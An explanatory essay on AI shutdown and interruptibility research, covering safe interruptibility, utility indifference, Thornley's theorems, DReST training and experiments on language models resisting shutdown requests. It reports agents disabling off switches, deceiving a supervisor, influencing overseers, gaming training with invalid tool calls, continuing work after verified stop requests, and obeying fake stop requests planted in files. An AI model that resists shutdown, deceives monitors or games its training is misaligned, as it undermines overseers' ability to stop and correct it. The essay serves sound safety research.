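V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0

The history hₜ is everything that happened up to step t, including the interruptions. V^π is the learned policy's expected reward from then on if nobody interrupts it again, and V* is the highest such expected reward for any policy. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) says more simply that the agent learns a policy that would collect rewards optimally if no more interruptions occurred.

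The schedule is necessary because the agent has to explore. If an operator stopped the robot on every trip and the button always worked, the robot could never learn what carrying a box was worth. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a schedule of θ = 1 − c/log t, with c at most 1, is sufficient. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore about 7 percent of button presses after a million steps, which few operators would accept in an emergency stop.

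### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and a similar algorithm called Sarsa both bootstrap, which means that they update one estimate with the help of another. Their rules differ in a single term:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of each update. Q-learning's update uses the best action available in the next state s′, whatever the agent does there, while Sarsa's uses the action a′ that the agent takes.

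Suppose carrying a box earns a reward of 1.0 and sorting earns 0.7, with no discounting. Going outside earns nothing, but once there, the robot can carry a box or come back empty-handed for 0. On half of its trips, the operator forces it to come back. Sarsa averages over what happens next, so it values going outside at 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the robot stays in and sorts. Q-learning uses the value of the better outdoor action, so it values going outside at 1.0 despite the interruptions. With a learning rate of 0.1, one interrupted trip would lower Sarsa's estimate from 1.0 to 0.9 and leave Q-learning's unchanged.

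Because Q-learning ignores the interruptions, the robot earns an average of 0.5 per trip as long as they continue, when it could earn 0.7 indoors. Orseau and Armstrong accept that loss because they want the robot to behave as if each interruption were the last.

They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under the usual conditions for it to converge, and that Sarsa is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible: after an interruption, it updates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. They also proved the property for a modified version of an ideal agent that learns to act well in any computable, deterministic environment, though no computer could run such an agent. They left open whether safe interruptibility extends to policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. Their example was the 1992 paper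 that introduced REINFORCE, the rule from which today's agentic training descends.

### The off switch on a grid

Leike and colleagues included a test of interruptibility in their gridworlds. The agent has to pass through a corridor with a tile that interrupts it half the time. An interrupted agent stays on the tile until the episode ends and loses a point at every step. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the tile, but reaching it makes the route longer. The hidden performance score counts only episodes without an interruption, so pressing the button doesn't raise that score.

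Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the button adds 4. The goal is worth 50 points and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct route then returns 40 without an interruption and about −100 with one, averaging −30, while the route past the button always returns 36. An agent that maximises reward will therefore press the button, even though the direct route is better on the hidden score, 40 to 36.

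Leike and colleagues trained two agents. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. As the theory predicted, Rainbow, an improved version of the Q-learning network that had played Atari games, did not. Rainbow's result depended on which action the program recorded. When the agent chose "left" and the mechanism forced it "up", the update had to use "up", and the team had to change their code to ensure this. Had the program recorded "left", the interruption would have looked like a property of the environment, and the agent would have had an incentive to avoid it.

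### Algorithms that work around overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that an algorithm's response to having its actions overridden depends on the objective it optimizes. The gridworld results had suggested that the response depends on whether the algorithm is on-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, or off-policy, like Q-learning, which can learn about a different policy. But virtual Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version of Sarsa, is on-policy and ignores overrides as completely as Q-learning does.

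They compared these two algorithms with ordinary Sarsa and with an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of a policy and favours those that earn the most total reward. One test used the off-switch grid and a smaller version of a grid where the agent can drink whisky. The whisky earns a small reward but makes most later moves random.

In another test, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Doing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, and the agent loses 3 points.

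| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Behaviour under the supervisor | Reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to exploit the real task; supervisor aborts it | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | The same | −3 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Exploits the simulation, avoids the real task | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Behaves well in simulation, exploits the real task | 3 |

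In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, which was to deceive the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, even though these algorithms earned low reward, because their open attempts reveal the flaw to the supervisor. They also cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions.

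An agent that ignores losing control of its actions also won't avoid damaging itself, as the whisky grid shows. A designer can get the right behavior in both grids by recording the drunken moves as events in the environment and the interruptions as the agent's own actions, but this requires knowing in advance which kind each override is.

### Why fixed weights removed the problem

Orseau and Armstrong pointed out that anyone can safely interrupt an agent that has finished learning. The difficulty arises only while it is still adapting. A released chatbot has finished learning in this sense. If a user presses "stop" halfway through an answer, the weights stay the same, so a thousand interruptions have no more effect on the next conversation than none. Whether a model resists a request to stop is a separate matter, since that depends on what the model has already learned. (A product that keeps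 written notes between sessions is a partial exception, because the model could note what tends to make its user stop it.)

The problem had little chance to arise during tuning with human feedback either, because each episode is a single answer, with no long task for an operator to interrupt. The shift to language models therefore explains the neglect of safe interruptibility better than the neglect of impact measures. The remedy had passed its test on the kind of agent it was meant for, but the shift removed the condition that made it necessary, which was learning while acting.

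### Attempts that reach a limit

Agentic RL brings back that condition, along with a learning rule that is vulnerable to interruptions. GRPO credits or blames every action in a rollout for the final score, so an interruption that lowers the score also makes the actions before it less likely. Langlois and Everitt did not test GRPO, but like their evolution strategy, it optimises for the reward that rollouts actually receive. A2C's behaviour on the grid also suggests that GRPO is vulnerable.

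Most interruptions during training come from limits on turns, time or tokens. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training a coding agent, limits each attempt to 150 turns and 90 minutes. Early in training, about a fifth of the attempts ran out of turns or tokens, often because the model kept writing and revising its own tests without submitting anything. Developers have to decide how the training update should treat such attempts. They discuss this as a question of training stability and don't mention safe interruptibility, so the comparison between the two is an inference from how the methods work.

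*DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe for training on mathematics problems, first gave a bad score to every answer that hit the length limit, which can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long. It then excluded those answers from the update instead, and accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 30 to 36 percent. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended the exclusion to coding agents, for attempts that reach the limit on text, steps or time. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* also enables a filter for overlong attempts, with limits of 200 turns and an hour. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar filter.

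Excluding interrupted attempts can reverse what training favours, as the warehouse robot shows. In a group of four attempts, two sort boxes for 0.7 each, one goes outside to carry a box for 1.0, and the fourth earns 0 because an operator interrupts it outdoors. The mean is 0.6. Without the division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.1 for each sorting attempt and +0.4 and −0.6 for the two outdoor attempts. On balance, training discourages going outside. If the trainer drops the interrupted attempt, the mean is 0.8, the remaining outdoor attempt gets +0.2, and each sorting attempt gets −0.1. Training now favours going outside, as Q-learning did. On the off-switch grid, dropping the interrupted episodes would likewise leave 40 for the direct route against 36 for the route past the button.

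### The bias from leaving attempts out

Orseau and Armstrong warned in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is also likely to bias what an agent learns. Removing them worked in the example because rain didn't affect a box's value. Suppose instead that rain ruins the boxes, so that carrying one in the rain is worth −1, and that the operator interrupts the robot for that reason. The only outdoor trips left in the data are then dry ones worth 1.0, so the robot learns to go outside. It also learns nothing about what to do when it rains.

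Q-learning would handle this case correctly. It treats "outside in the rain" as a separate state, in which the best action is to come back for a reward of 0. Going outside is then worth 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the robot stays in and sorts. To learn this, the robot must sometimes carry a box in the rain without anyone stopping it, which is why θ has to start below 1. Exclusion is therefore only a crude substitute for safe interruptibility. It reliably gives the same result only when interruptions are unrelated to how the attempt was going.

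Whether an attempt hits a length limit is usually related to how it is going. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) found that overlong attempts often came from an agent stuck in a loop. Discarding these attempts meant that the agent received no penalty for looping and could do it more often as training went on. The researchers preferred a penalty that grows with the number of steps beyond a threshold.

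An agent can also learn to keep its attempts out of the training update. Cursor's coding model did this by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because attempts with invalid calls were left out. Leike and colleagues had asked for agents that neither seek nor avoid interruptions. Counting interrupted attempts as failures encourages an agent to avoid interruptions, while leaving those attempts out of the update can encourage it to seek them.

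*SWE-Master* handles the two kinds of interruption differently. If a sandbox fails to start because of faulty hardware, the trainer leaves the attempt out, which should cause little bias because the model did not cause the failure. If the model runs out of turns, tokens or time, the trainer grades the code as it stands and halves the reward. About 24 percent of the attempts that ended without a submission had fixed the bug, and a score of zero would have trained the model as if they had failed.

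Together AI drew the opposite conclusion from similar cases. An agent may find the right fix in its first ten steps and then alter files at random until time runs out, and rewarding that attempt would also reinforce the random edits. Its comparison of runs with and without the filter suggests that excluding such attempts prevents or delays a collapse in reward. *SWE-Master* reports that giving them zero reward led to a collapse and that giving them half marks helped prevent it. The two projects started from different models, and neither measured whether an agent had learned to avoid interruption, so they don't settle which treatment is safer.

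*Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that turning off learning when someone presses the button is not enough if the trial also ends there, because the trial's total reward still falls. It proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation, where it carries on and collects the reward it would have earned. That was hard to arrange for a physical robot, but a coding agent already works in a sandbox that a trainer can copy. The trainer could stop the original, let the copy run to the end and use its score. This would take extra computation, so it would do little for attempts that hit a length limit, which developers impose to save computation.

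### Limits that the agent should plan for

Indifference may not be the right aim when the limit is known in advance. Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of an agent that people switch off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should not resist, but it should bring its work to a safe point beforehand. They thought this might require a completely different solution.

Developers of agentic training have moved in that direction. *SWE-Master* tells the model after every turn how many steps remain. *DAPO* first excluded overlong answers, then added a penalty that begins at 16,384 tokens and grows evenly to one point at 20,480. The penalty raised accuracy from 38 to 41 percent. Xue and colleagues penalise overlong responses in the same way. All of these methods teach the model to account for the limit, which is what safe interruptibility was designed to prevent.

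This is harmless as long as the model can avoid the cut-off only by finishing sooner. It would be riskier if the program that enforces the limit ran inside the sandbox, where a model with a command line might be able to stop it. A rollout that stopped the program and then solved the task would earn full marks, and training would make every command in it more likely. Running the timer outside the sandbox prevents this without changing the learning rule.

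### Sessions that people stop

The original problem returns most fully when a company trains a model on live use, because a person does the interrupting. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of such training for a tool that suggests code. The program records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or edits something else, so a user who looks away to answer the phone teaches the model that its suggestion was bad.

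For short suggestions, such errors probably average out. They matter more for an agent that works on a project for half an hour. Suppose people often stop it when it is about to change a database, sometimes because the change is wrong and sometimes because they want to look at it first. If every stop counts as a failure, the data would reward the agent for avoiding stops. It may respond harmlessly by learning to leave databases alone, as the robot learned to stay indoors. But it may also learn to make the change early or less noticeably, before anyone can stop it, and that would be harmful.

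Ignoring the stops would also be a mistake. Orseau and Armstrong could treat an interruption as irrelevant to the task because they assumed that the reward was already correct. In live training, people's reactions are the reward, and a user who halts an agent as it deletes the wrong folder is giving it some of the most useful feedback it will get. Safe interruptibility would discard this feedback, which an agent in an assistance game would learn from.

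A designer could resolve this on the grid by deciding how to record each kind of override. A company that trains on live sessions would need to know why each user pressed "stop", which a single button does not reveal. Separate buttons for "this is wrong" and "not now" would supply some of that information, so the company could train on the first and exclude the second.

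## Indifference to shutdown

Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from interruptions. A separate worry is that an agent which understands that people can stop it will act to prevent them. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, because it will achieve less of that goal after a shutdown. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A model with fixed weights could resist shutdown as easily as one still in training.

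The robot in the off-switch game also has a reason to stay on if it is confidently wrong about what people want. Some researchers therefore looked for an agent that does not care whether anyone stops it.

### A correction to the utility function

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a scenario in which a person watches over an AI, ready to detonate explosives and destroy it at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI could defeat this precaution by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, but it would have no reason to do so if it were indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

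*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) turned the idea into a formal problem. Its agent maximises the average value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The agent acts once, learns whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. A good utility function would make the agent shut down if the button is pressed and pursue its normal goal otherwise. It would give the agent no reason to prevent or cause a press, and would make it build only machines that also obey the button.

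Suppose a robot's normal work is worth 10, and its programmers will press its shutdown button with probability 0.5. The robot can give up 1 point of work to either deceive them, which lowers that probability to 0.1, or misbehave, which raises it to 0.9. Its choice depends on the value its designer assigns to shutting down after a press.

| Value of shutting down | Leave the button alone | Deceive | Misbehave |
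|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the robot assigns shutdown a value of 0, it deceives its programmers. If the value is 20, it provokes them into pressing the button, which may be worse because the surest way to do that is to cause some harm. It avoids manipulating them only if the value is between 7.75 and 10.25.

A fixed number would not stay right for long. If the robot's work suddenly became worth 100, the robot would again have a reason to stay on. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a variation on Armstrong's method, which recalculates the value of shutdown for every first action a:

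U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[ U_N | no press; a ] − E[ U_S | press; a ]

U_N is the utility of the normal work, and U_S is a second utility function that rewards shutting down properly. The correction f adds the U_N the robot would have expected without a press and subtracts the U_S it expects from shutting down. The expected value of an action a is then E[U_N | no press; a], whether or not anyone presses the button. Deceiving and misbehaving are each worth 9 and leaving the button alone is worth 10, whatever the probability of a press.

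The agent now chooses its first action as if nobody will press the button, so it will accept no loss to make sure that a shutdown would work. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy construction machinery. If making the machines stop on command would take slightly longer, the agent leaves that feature out. However severely U_S punishes runaway machinery, f cancels the punishment. *Human Control* (2023) allows for this kind of failure in its definitions by separating the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, which also requires any subagents to stop.

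The agent may also arrange for the button to be pressed when things go badly, because it chooses actions by their expected utility given no press. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility given no press is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, and the expected utility given no press rises to 10, so it builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button for it.

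Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might deal with the coin, but they saw the neglect of subagents as fairly central to the method. They were no more hopeful about penalties for deception, because the agent would still have a reason to search for tricks that the penalty didn't cover. They concluded that nobody had a solution. Utility indifference therefore already had unsolved problems five years before GPT-3. The shift to language models added a practical obstacle, since a language model has no explicit utility function that an engineer could add f to.

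### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley showed that the difficulty goes beyond agents that maximise a utility function. Thornley proved three theorems about what an agent will do, assuming only that its preferences follow some rules that look harmless.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome without one, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one. The proof assumes that the agent thinks one step ahead, has consistent preferences, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome and has no objection to tampering with the button in itself.

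An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that a useful agent will rarely lack one. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can discover 0 to 5 facts in a short life, which ends with an early shutdown, or 0 to 5 in a long one, and it prefers more facts in a life of a given length. That makes 36 pairs of one short and one long life. If the agent is indifferent between 3 facts in a short life and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 in a long life to 3 in a short one. By the same reasoning, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

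The third theorem concerns how much the agent will sacrifice to change when it is shut down. Suppose the agent is patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today, and does not mind whether a shutdown comes tomorrow or after another day without discoveries. It will then give up all 50 of today's facts to put off tomorrow's shutdown and find 101. More patient agents will give up more, but an agent with very little patience would not be much use.

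Developers could try to train an aversion to tampering with the shutdown button, which would break one of the first theorem's conditions. Thornley doubts this could provide real assurance. An agent punished for blocking access to the button might learn to avoid only that, and there are many other ways to interfere, including persuasion and promises. The aversion might also be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent has unusually much to gain.

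*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, proposes making shutdown an agent's final goal instead of making the agent indifferent to it. The agent would do useful work as a means to being shut down. If it worked out how to escape human control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that it would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, like the robot in the bottom row of the table, but argue that this problem is not so serious.

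### Preferences between equally long lives

Thornley's own proposal drops a rule called completeness, which the second and third theorems depend on. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option makes it prefer that option. But people often lack a preference without being exactly indifferent. Someone torn between two careers may remain torn when one of them offers a slightly higher salary.

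The proposal is to train agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. The fact-finding agent would prefer 5 facts to 4 if both trajectories were short or both were long, but would have no preference between any short trajectory and any long one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences and treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game.

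Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. When the agent can control exactly how long it lives, it should therefore pick a length at random and then do as well as it can in that time.

In the real world, actions usually change only the probability of shutdown. Thornley proved that, with some further conditions, such an agent will choose option X over option Y whenever

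Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where the sum is over the possible lengths l, and u(X | l) is the utility the agent expects from X if its life has length l. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear, so the agent behaves as if it cannot affect when it will be shut down.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to have a short life worth 2 or a long life worth 10, for an average of 6. It can raise the chance of a long life to 90 percent by distracting its overseer, but the effort reduces the value of either life by 1. The average rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, so an ordinary maximiser distracts the overseer. The neutral agent adds the values of the two lives without weighting them by probability. It gets 2 + 10 = 12 if it leaves the overseer alone and 1 + 9 = 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the overseer alone.

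Neutrality does not fully solve the subagent problem that defeated utility indifference. A neutral agent will build other agents if they help it no matter when it is shut down, and the rule does not require those agents to be neutral. One reply is that an exact copy would also be neutral, and that the original agent would not give up anything to hide what it was building, so people would have a fair chance of noticing.

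### A reward for varying the length

No ordinary reward trains an agent to choose at random, since one option nearly always scores a little better. A reward called DReST, short for "discounted reward for same-length trajectories", does so by paying less each time the agent repeats a length. The agent plays the same small environment many times, without being able to observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In round i, a coin of value c earns

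r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · (c/m)

The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, and a is how often the agent has already chosen this length. There are k possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a life of this length.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two episode lengths. By default, the agent has time to reach a coin worth 2. If it first steps on a button that delays shutdown, it can reach a coin worth 4. Dividing the value collected by m, the most the agent can collect in an episode of that length, makes the best short and long episodes equally rewarding, at 2/2 and 4/4. An agent that delays shutdown but collects only the smaller coin gets 2/4, so it still has a reason to do well within each length.

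With λ = 0.9, the value for the gridworld agents, either life earns 1 in the first round. In the second, repeating the same length earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, and switching earns 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05. An agent that always chooses the long life earns 1.95 over the two rounds, while one that tosses a coin averages 2.00. After 31 long lives in a row, another would earn about 0.20 and a short one about 5.1. Strict alternation would earn more than tossing a coin, but it requires remembering earlier choices. For an agent without that memory, the best policy is to choose each length with probability one half and then collect as much as possible.

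This approach needs a reward that designers can write and repeated attempts at the same task, both of which agentic RL supplies. Unlike the correction f, it doesn't need access to a utility function inside the agent. GRPO already runs a group of separate attempts at each task, with no information passing between them. A trainer could in principle count how many attempts in a group had ended early and adjust the scores. Calculating m would be harder for a software task, though Cullen and colleagues say a rough estimate would be enough.

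### From gridworlds to language models

An earlier experiment tested DReST on simple agents in a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, trained neural networks on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward for collecting coins.

The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice between two lengths, which is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when the agent always chooses the same one. Agents trained with the ordinary reward scored 0. Those trained with DReST scored about 0.75 (PPO) and 0.77 (A2C). A score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79 percent of the time.

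Usefulness was the share of available coins that an agent collected, given the length it had chosen. On the new grids, DReST agents were more useful than ordinary agents, by 11 percent with PPO and 18 percent with A2C. On the training grids, the ordinary agents were more useful. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from adapting too closely to the training grids. If so, the gain is a side benefit of randomness and provides little evidence about shutdown.

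In their first test on a language model, the researchers described similar grids in words to a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama. It learned to choose the best short life and the best long life almost equally often. The researchers then offered models a chance to influence a human overseer, which would raise their expected reward but reduce human oversight. Models with ordinary training took the offer in 91 percent of cases, and DReST models in 47 percent.

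The team later used larger models and more varied prompts from 40 families of tasks. During training, the models chose only between guaranteed outcomes. In the test, they chose between gambles. As in the example of the distracted overseer, interference always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each length of life.

| Model | Mean probability of influencing shutdown, before | After DReST | Prompts on which influencing was the likeliest choice, before | After |
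|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 | 59% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 53% | 0% |

What the models learned therefore carried over to a type of decision they had not trained on. Even after training, though, they gave interference a probability between a fifth and a third, which would be far too high for an agent that makes many such decisions. They were also answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and nobody has shown that the effect would persist on a long task with real tools.

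### Whether current models resist

The theorems concern agents that may not exist yet. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether today's models resist being stopped, in a 2026 paper that Thorstad summarises. They gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would shut the model down. The experimenters counted a model as resisting if it still managed to reach later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

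Those models had no instruction to allow the shutdown. A user instruction to comply reduced resistance to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Explaining that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task left Grok 4's resistance at 67 percent. That figure fell to 2 percent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind responded to the first reports of these experiments in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They built a similar test with a stricter standard, counting any response other than immediate shutdown as non-compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7 percent of the time with no advance instruction about shutdown and 84 percent when the user had told it to allow one. Its written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish the problems,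 which the user had also told it to do.

Gemini complied with shutdown in all 1,000 attempts once the instructions explicitly gave shutdown precedence and explained how to comply. It also complied in another 1,000 attempts in which the instructions added that a newer model would replace it and that its files would be wiped. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. Under the original instructions, Gemini complied every time when the shutdown request came only after it had submitted its answers.

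This is good evidence against a general drive to survive, which should have been clearest when the model faced deletion. It is weaker evidence that clear wording solves the problem, because no failures in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and the clarified instructions in Schlatter's experiments had worked less well. Google DeepMind also notes that Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. It did so in a third of the cases where it failed to comply without an advance instruction, and in 89 percent of the smaller number where it failed despite one.

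One commenter objected that the result did not resolve the original worry. Soares and colleagues had expected agents to avoid shutdown because it interferes with their other goals, without assuming a survival instinct. A model that stays on to finish its mathematics problems fits that expectation. The objection seems right about the theory, but the experiments show that a paragraph of instructions was enough to override the tendency, at least in these models.

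### 63,000 requests to stop

A single artificial puzzle is a narrow basis for either conclusion. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which Thornley co-authored, broadened the evidence by inserting requests to stop into recordings of ordinary work. It used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). It tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

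The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. A model failed to comply if it postponed or refused the request, or carried on with its task. The overall rates of non-compliance were 0.8 percent on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7 percent of the Terminal-Bench tests but only 0.9 percent of those on SWE-bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent on all three.

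In separate runs, Biyani and colleagues sent the same requests as plain text, with no trusted operator and no signature to check. They also planted fake requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The correct response to these fakes was to carry on. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results.

| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stopped for a planted request |
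|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When models had no way to check who was asking, those that readily obeyed real requests tended to obey fake ones too. An attacker could easily sabotage a model that stops for anyone by leaving a sentence in a file. DeepSeek did fairly well at both obeying real requests and rejecting fake ones, so the trade-off is not absolute, and 32 fake requests per model is a small sample. But Fable 5's non-compliance disappeared when it had a signature to check, which suggests that much of what looks like resistance is caution about unverified commands.

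Caution does not explain every case. Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the reasons given in the non-compliant responses from the main tests.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

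On SWE-chat, 61 percent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had verified from the signature that the request was genuine. In one SWE-bench case, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". Some models treated a warning about their token budget as a reason to work faster, although it ended with an order to stop. These explanations resemble Gemini's concern for its mathematics problems, though a stated reason may not be the real cause.

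Agentic training could plausibly encourage this behaviour. If a program scores only the finished work, an attempt that obeys a request to stop gets 0 and one that ignores it and finishes gets 1. Biyani and colleagues did not test whether such training was responsible. Their method measures only what a model does after a request arrives, so a model that manipulated its operator into never sending one would get a perfect score. The theorems are mainly about this kind of prevention.

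### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (June 2026) accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations but questions how much follows from this. Arguments about existential risk need the stronger claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would shut down on request when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe. He argues that neither the experiments nor the theorems establish that claim.

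Thorstad answers Thornley's first theorem with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A request changes the situation because it suggests that something may be going badly wrong, and because an agent with some respect for people's wishes will not be indifferent to defying them. This can work even if the agent is not perfectly aligned, just as Thorstad's dog sometimes disobeys him but poses no threat to his life.

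The point about evidence repeats the reasoning of the off-switch game, and it has the same weakness when an agent is sure that it knows better. The point about respect assumes that training has at least partly succeeded. Thorstad can fairly reply that anyone predicting a catastrophe must defend the opposite assumption. Still, people want an off switch mainly in case training goes wrong, and Thornley's theorems describe what to expect then.

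Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, from *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider an agent in a new situation, where training has not determined what it values. For each reward function that favours shutting down, there is another that swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. A patient agent with the second function will stay on. If nine such states are available, at most one in ten of these reward functions favours shutdown.

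The argument that the agent will probably resist shutdown assumes that it is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad finds this implausible, since someone who has learned not to steal goats will not steal an albino snake merely because the situation is new. The objection is strong because pretrained models do generalise in this way, which is one of the main differences between them and the agents of 2016. But it is more reassuring about a model's judgement than about its behaviour. In an unfamiliar situation, Claude Mythos 5 carried out an attack even though it could recognise that the attack would harm a stranger.

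Thorstad notes that Schlatter and colleagues studied one harmless task and that the hard-to-remove resistance came largely from one model. ShutdownMod has since covered many more tasks. Its low rates of resistance to verified requests support Thorstad's view that models mostly stop when someone asks clearly, but several models sometimes kept working even after confirming that the request was genuine. None of these tests involved anything close to a catastrophe.

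### What neutrality costs

Thorstad also objects that fear of shutdown resistance has produced remedies, such as DReST, that make agents worse at their jobs. A neutral agent ignores the fact that running longer would let it do more. He compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to prison.

The gains of 11 and 18 percent do not resolve this, because usefulness measures only how much an agent collects relative to the most it could have collected in the length of life it chose. In the example with two coins, an ordinary agent always delays shutdown and collects 4. A neutral agent collects 2 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 3, yet still gets the maximum usefulness score. If the larger coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral agent would average 51.

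Thorstad observes that adding coins can make the loss as large as one likes. That is true of the number of coins lost, but with two possible lengths of life, the neutral agent can never lose more than half of the coins available. In the first language-model test, the DReST model chose the longer life 436 times in 1,000. Given the range of coin values, it would have collected roughly 9 percent less than a model that always chose the longer life. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test.

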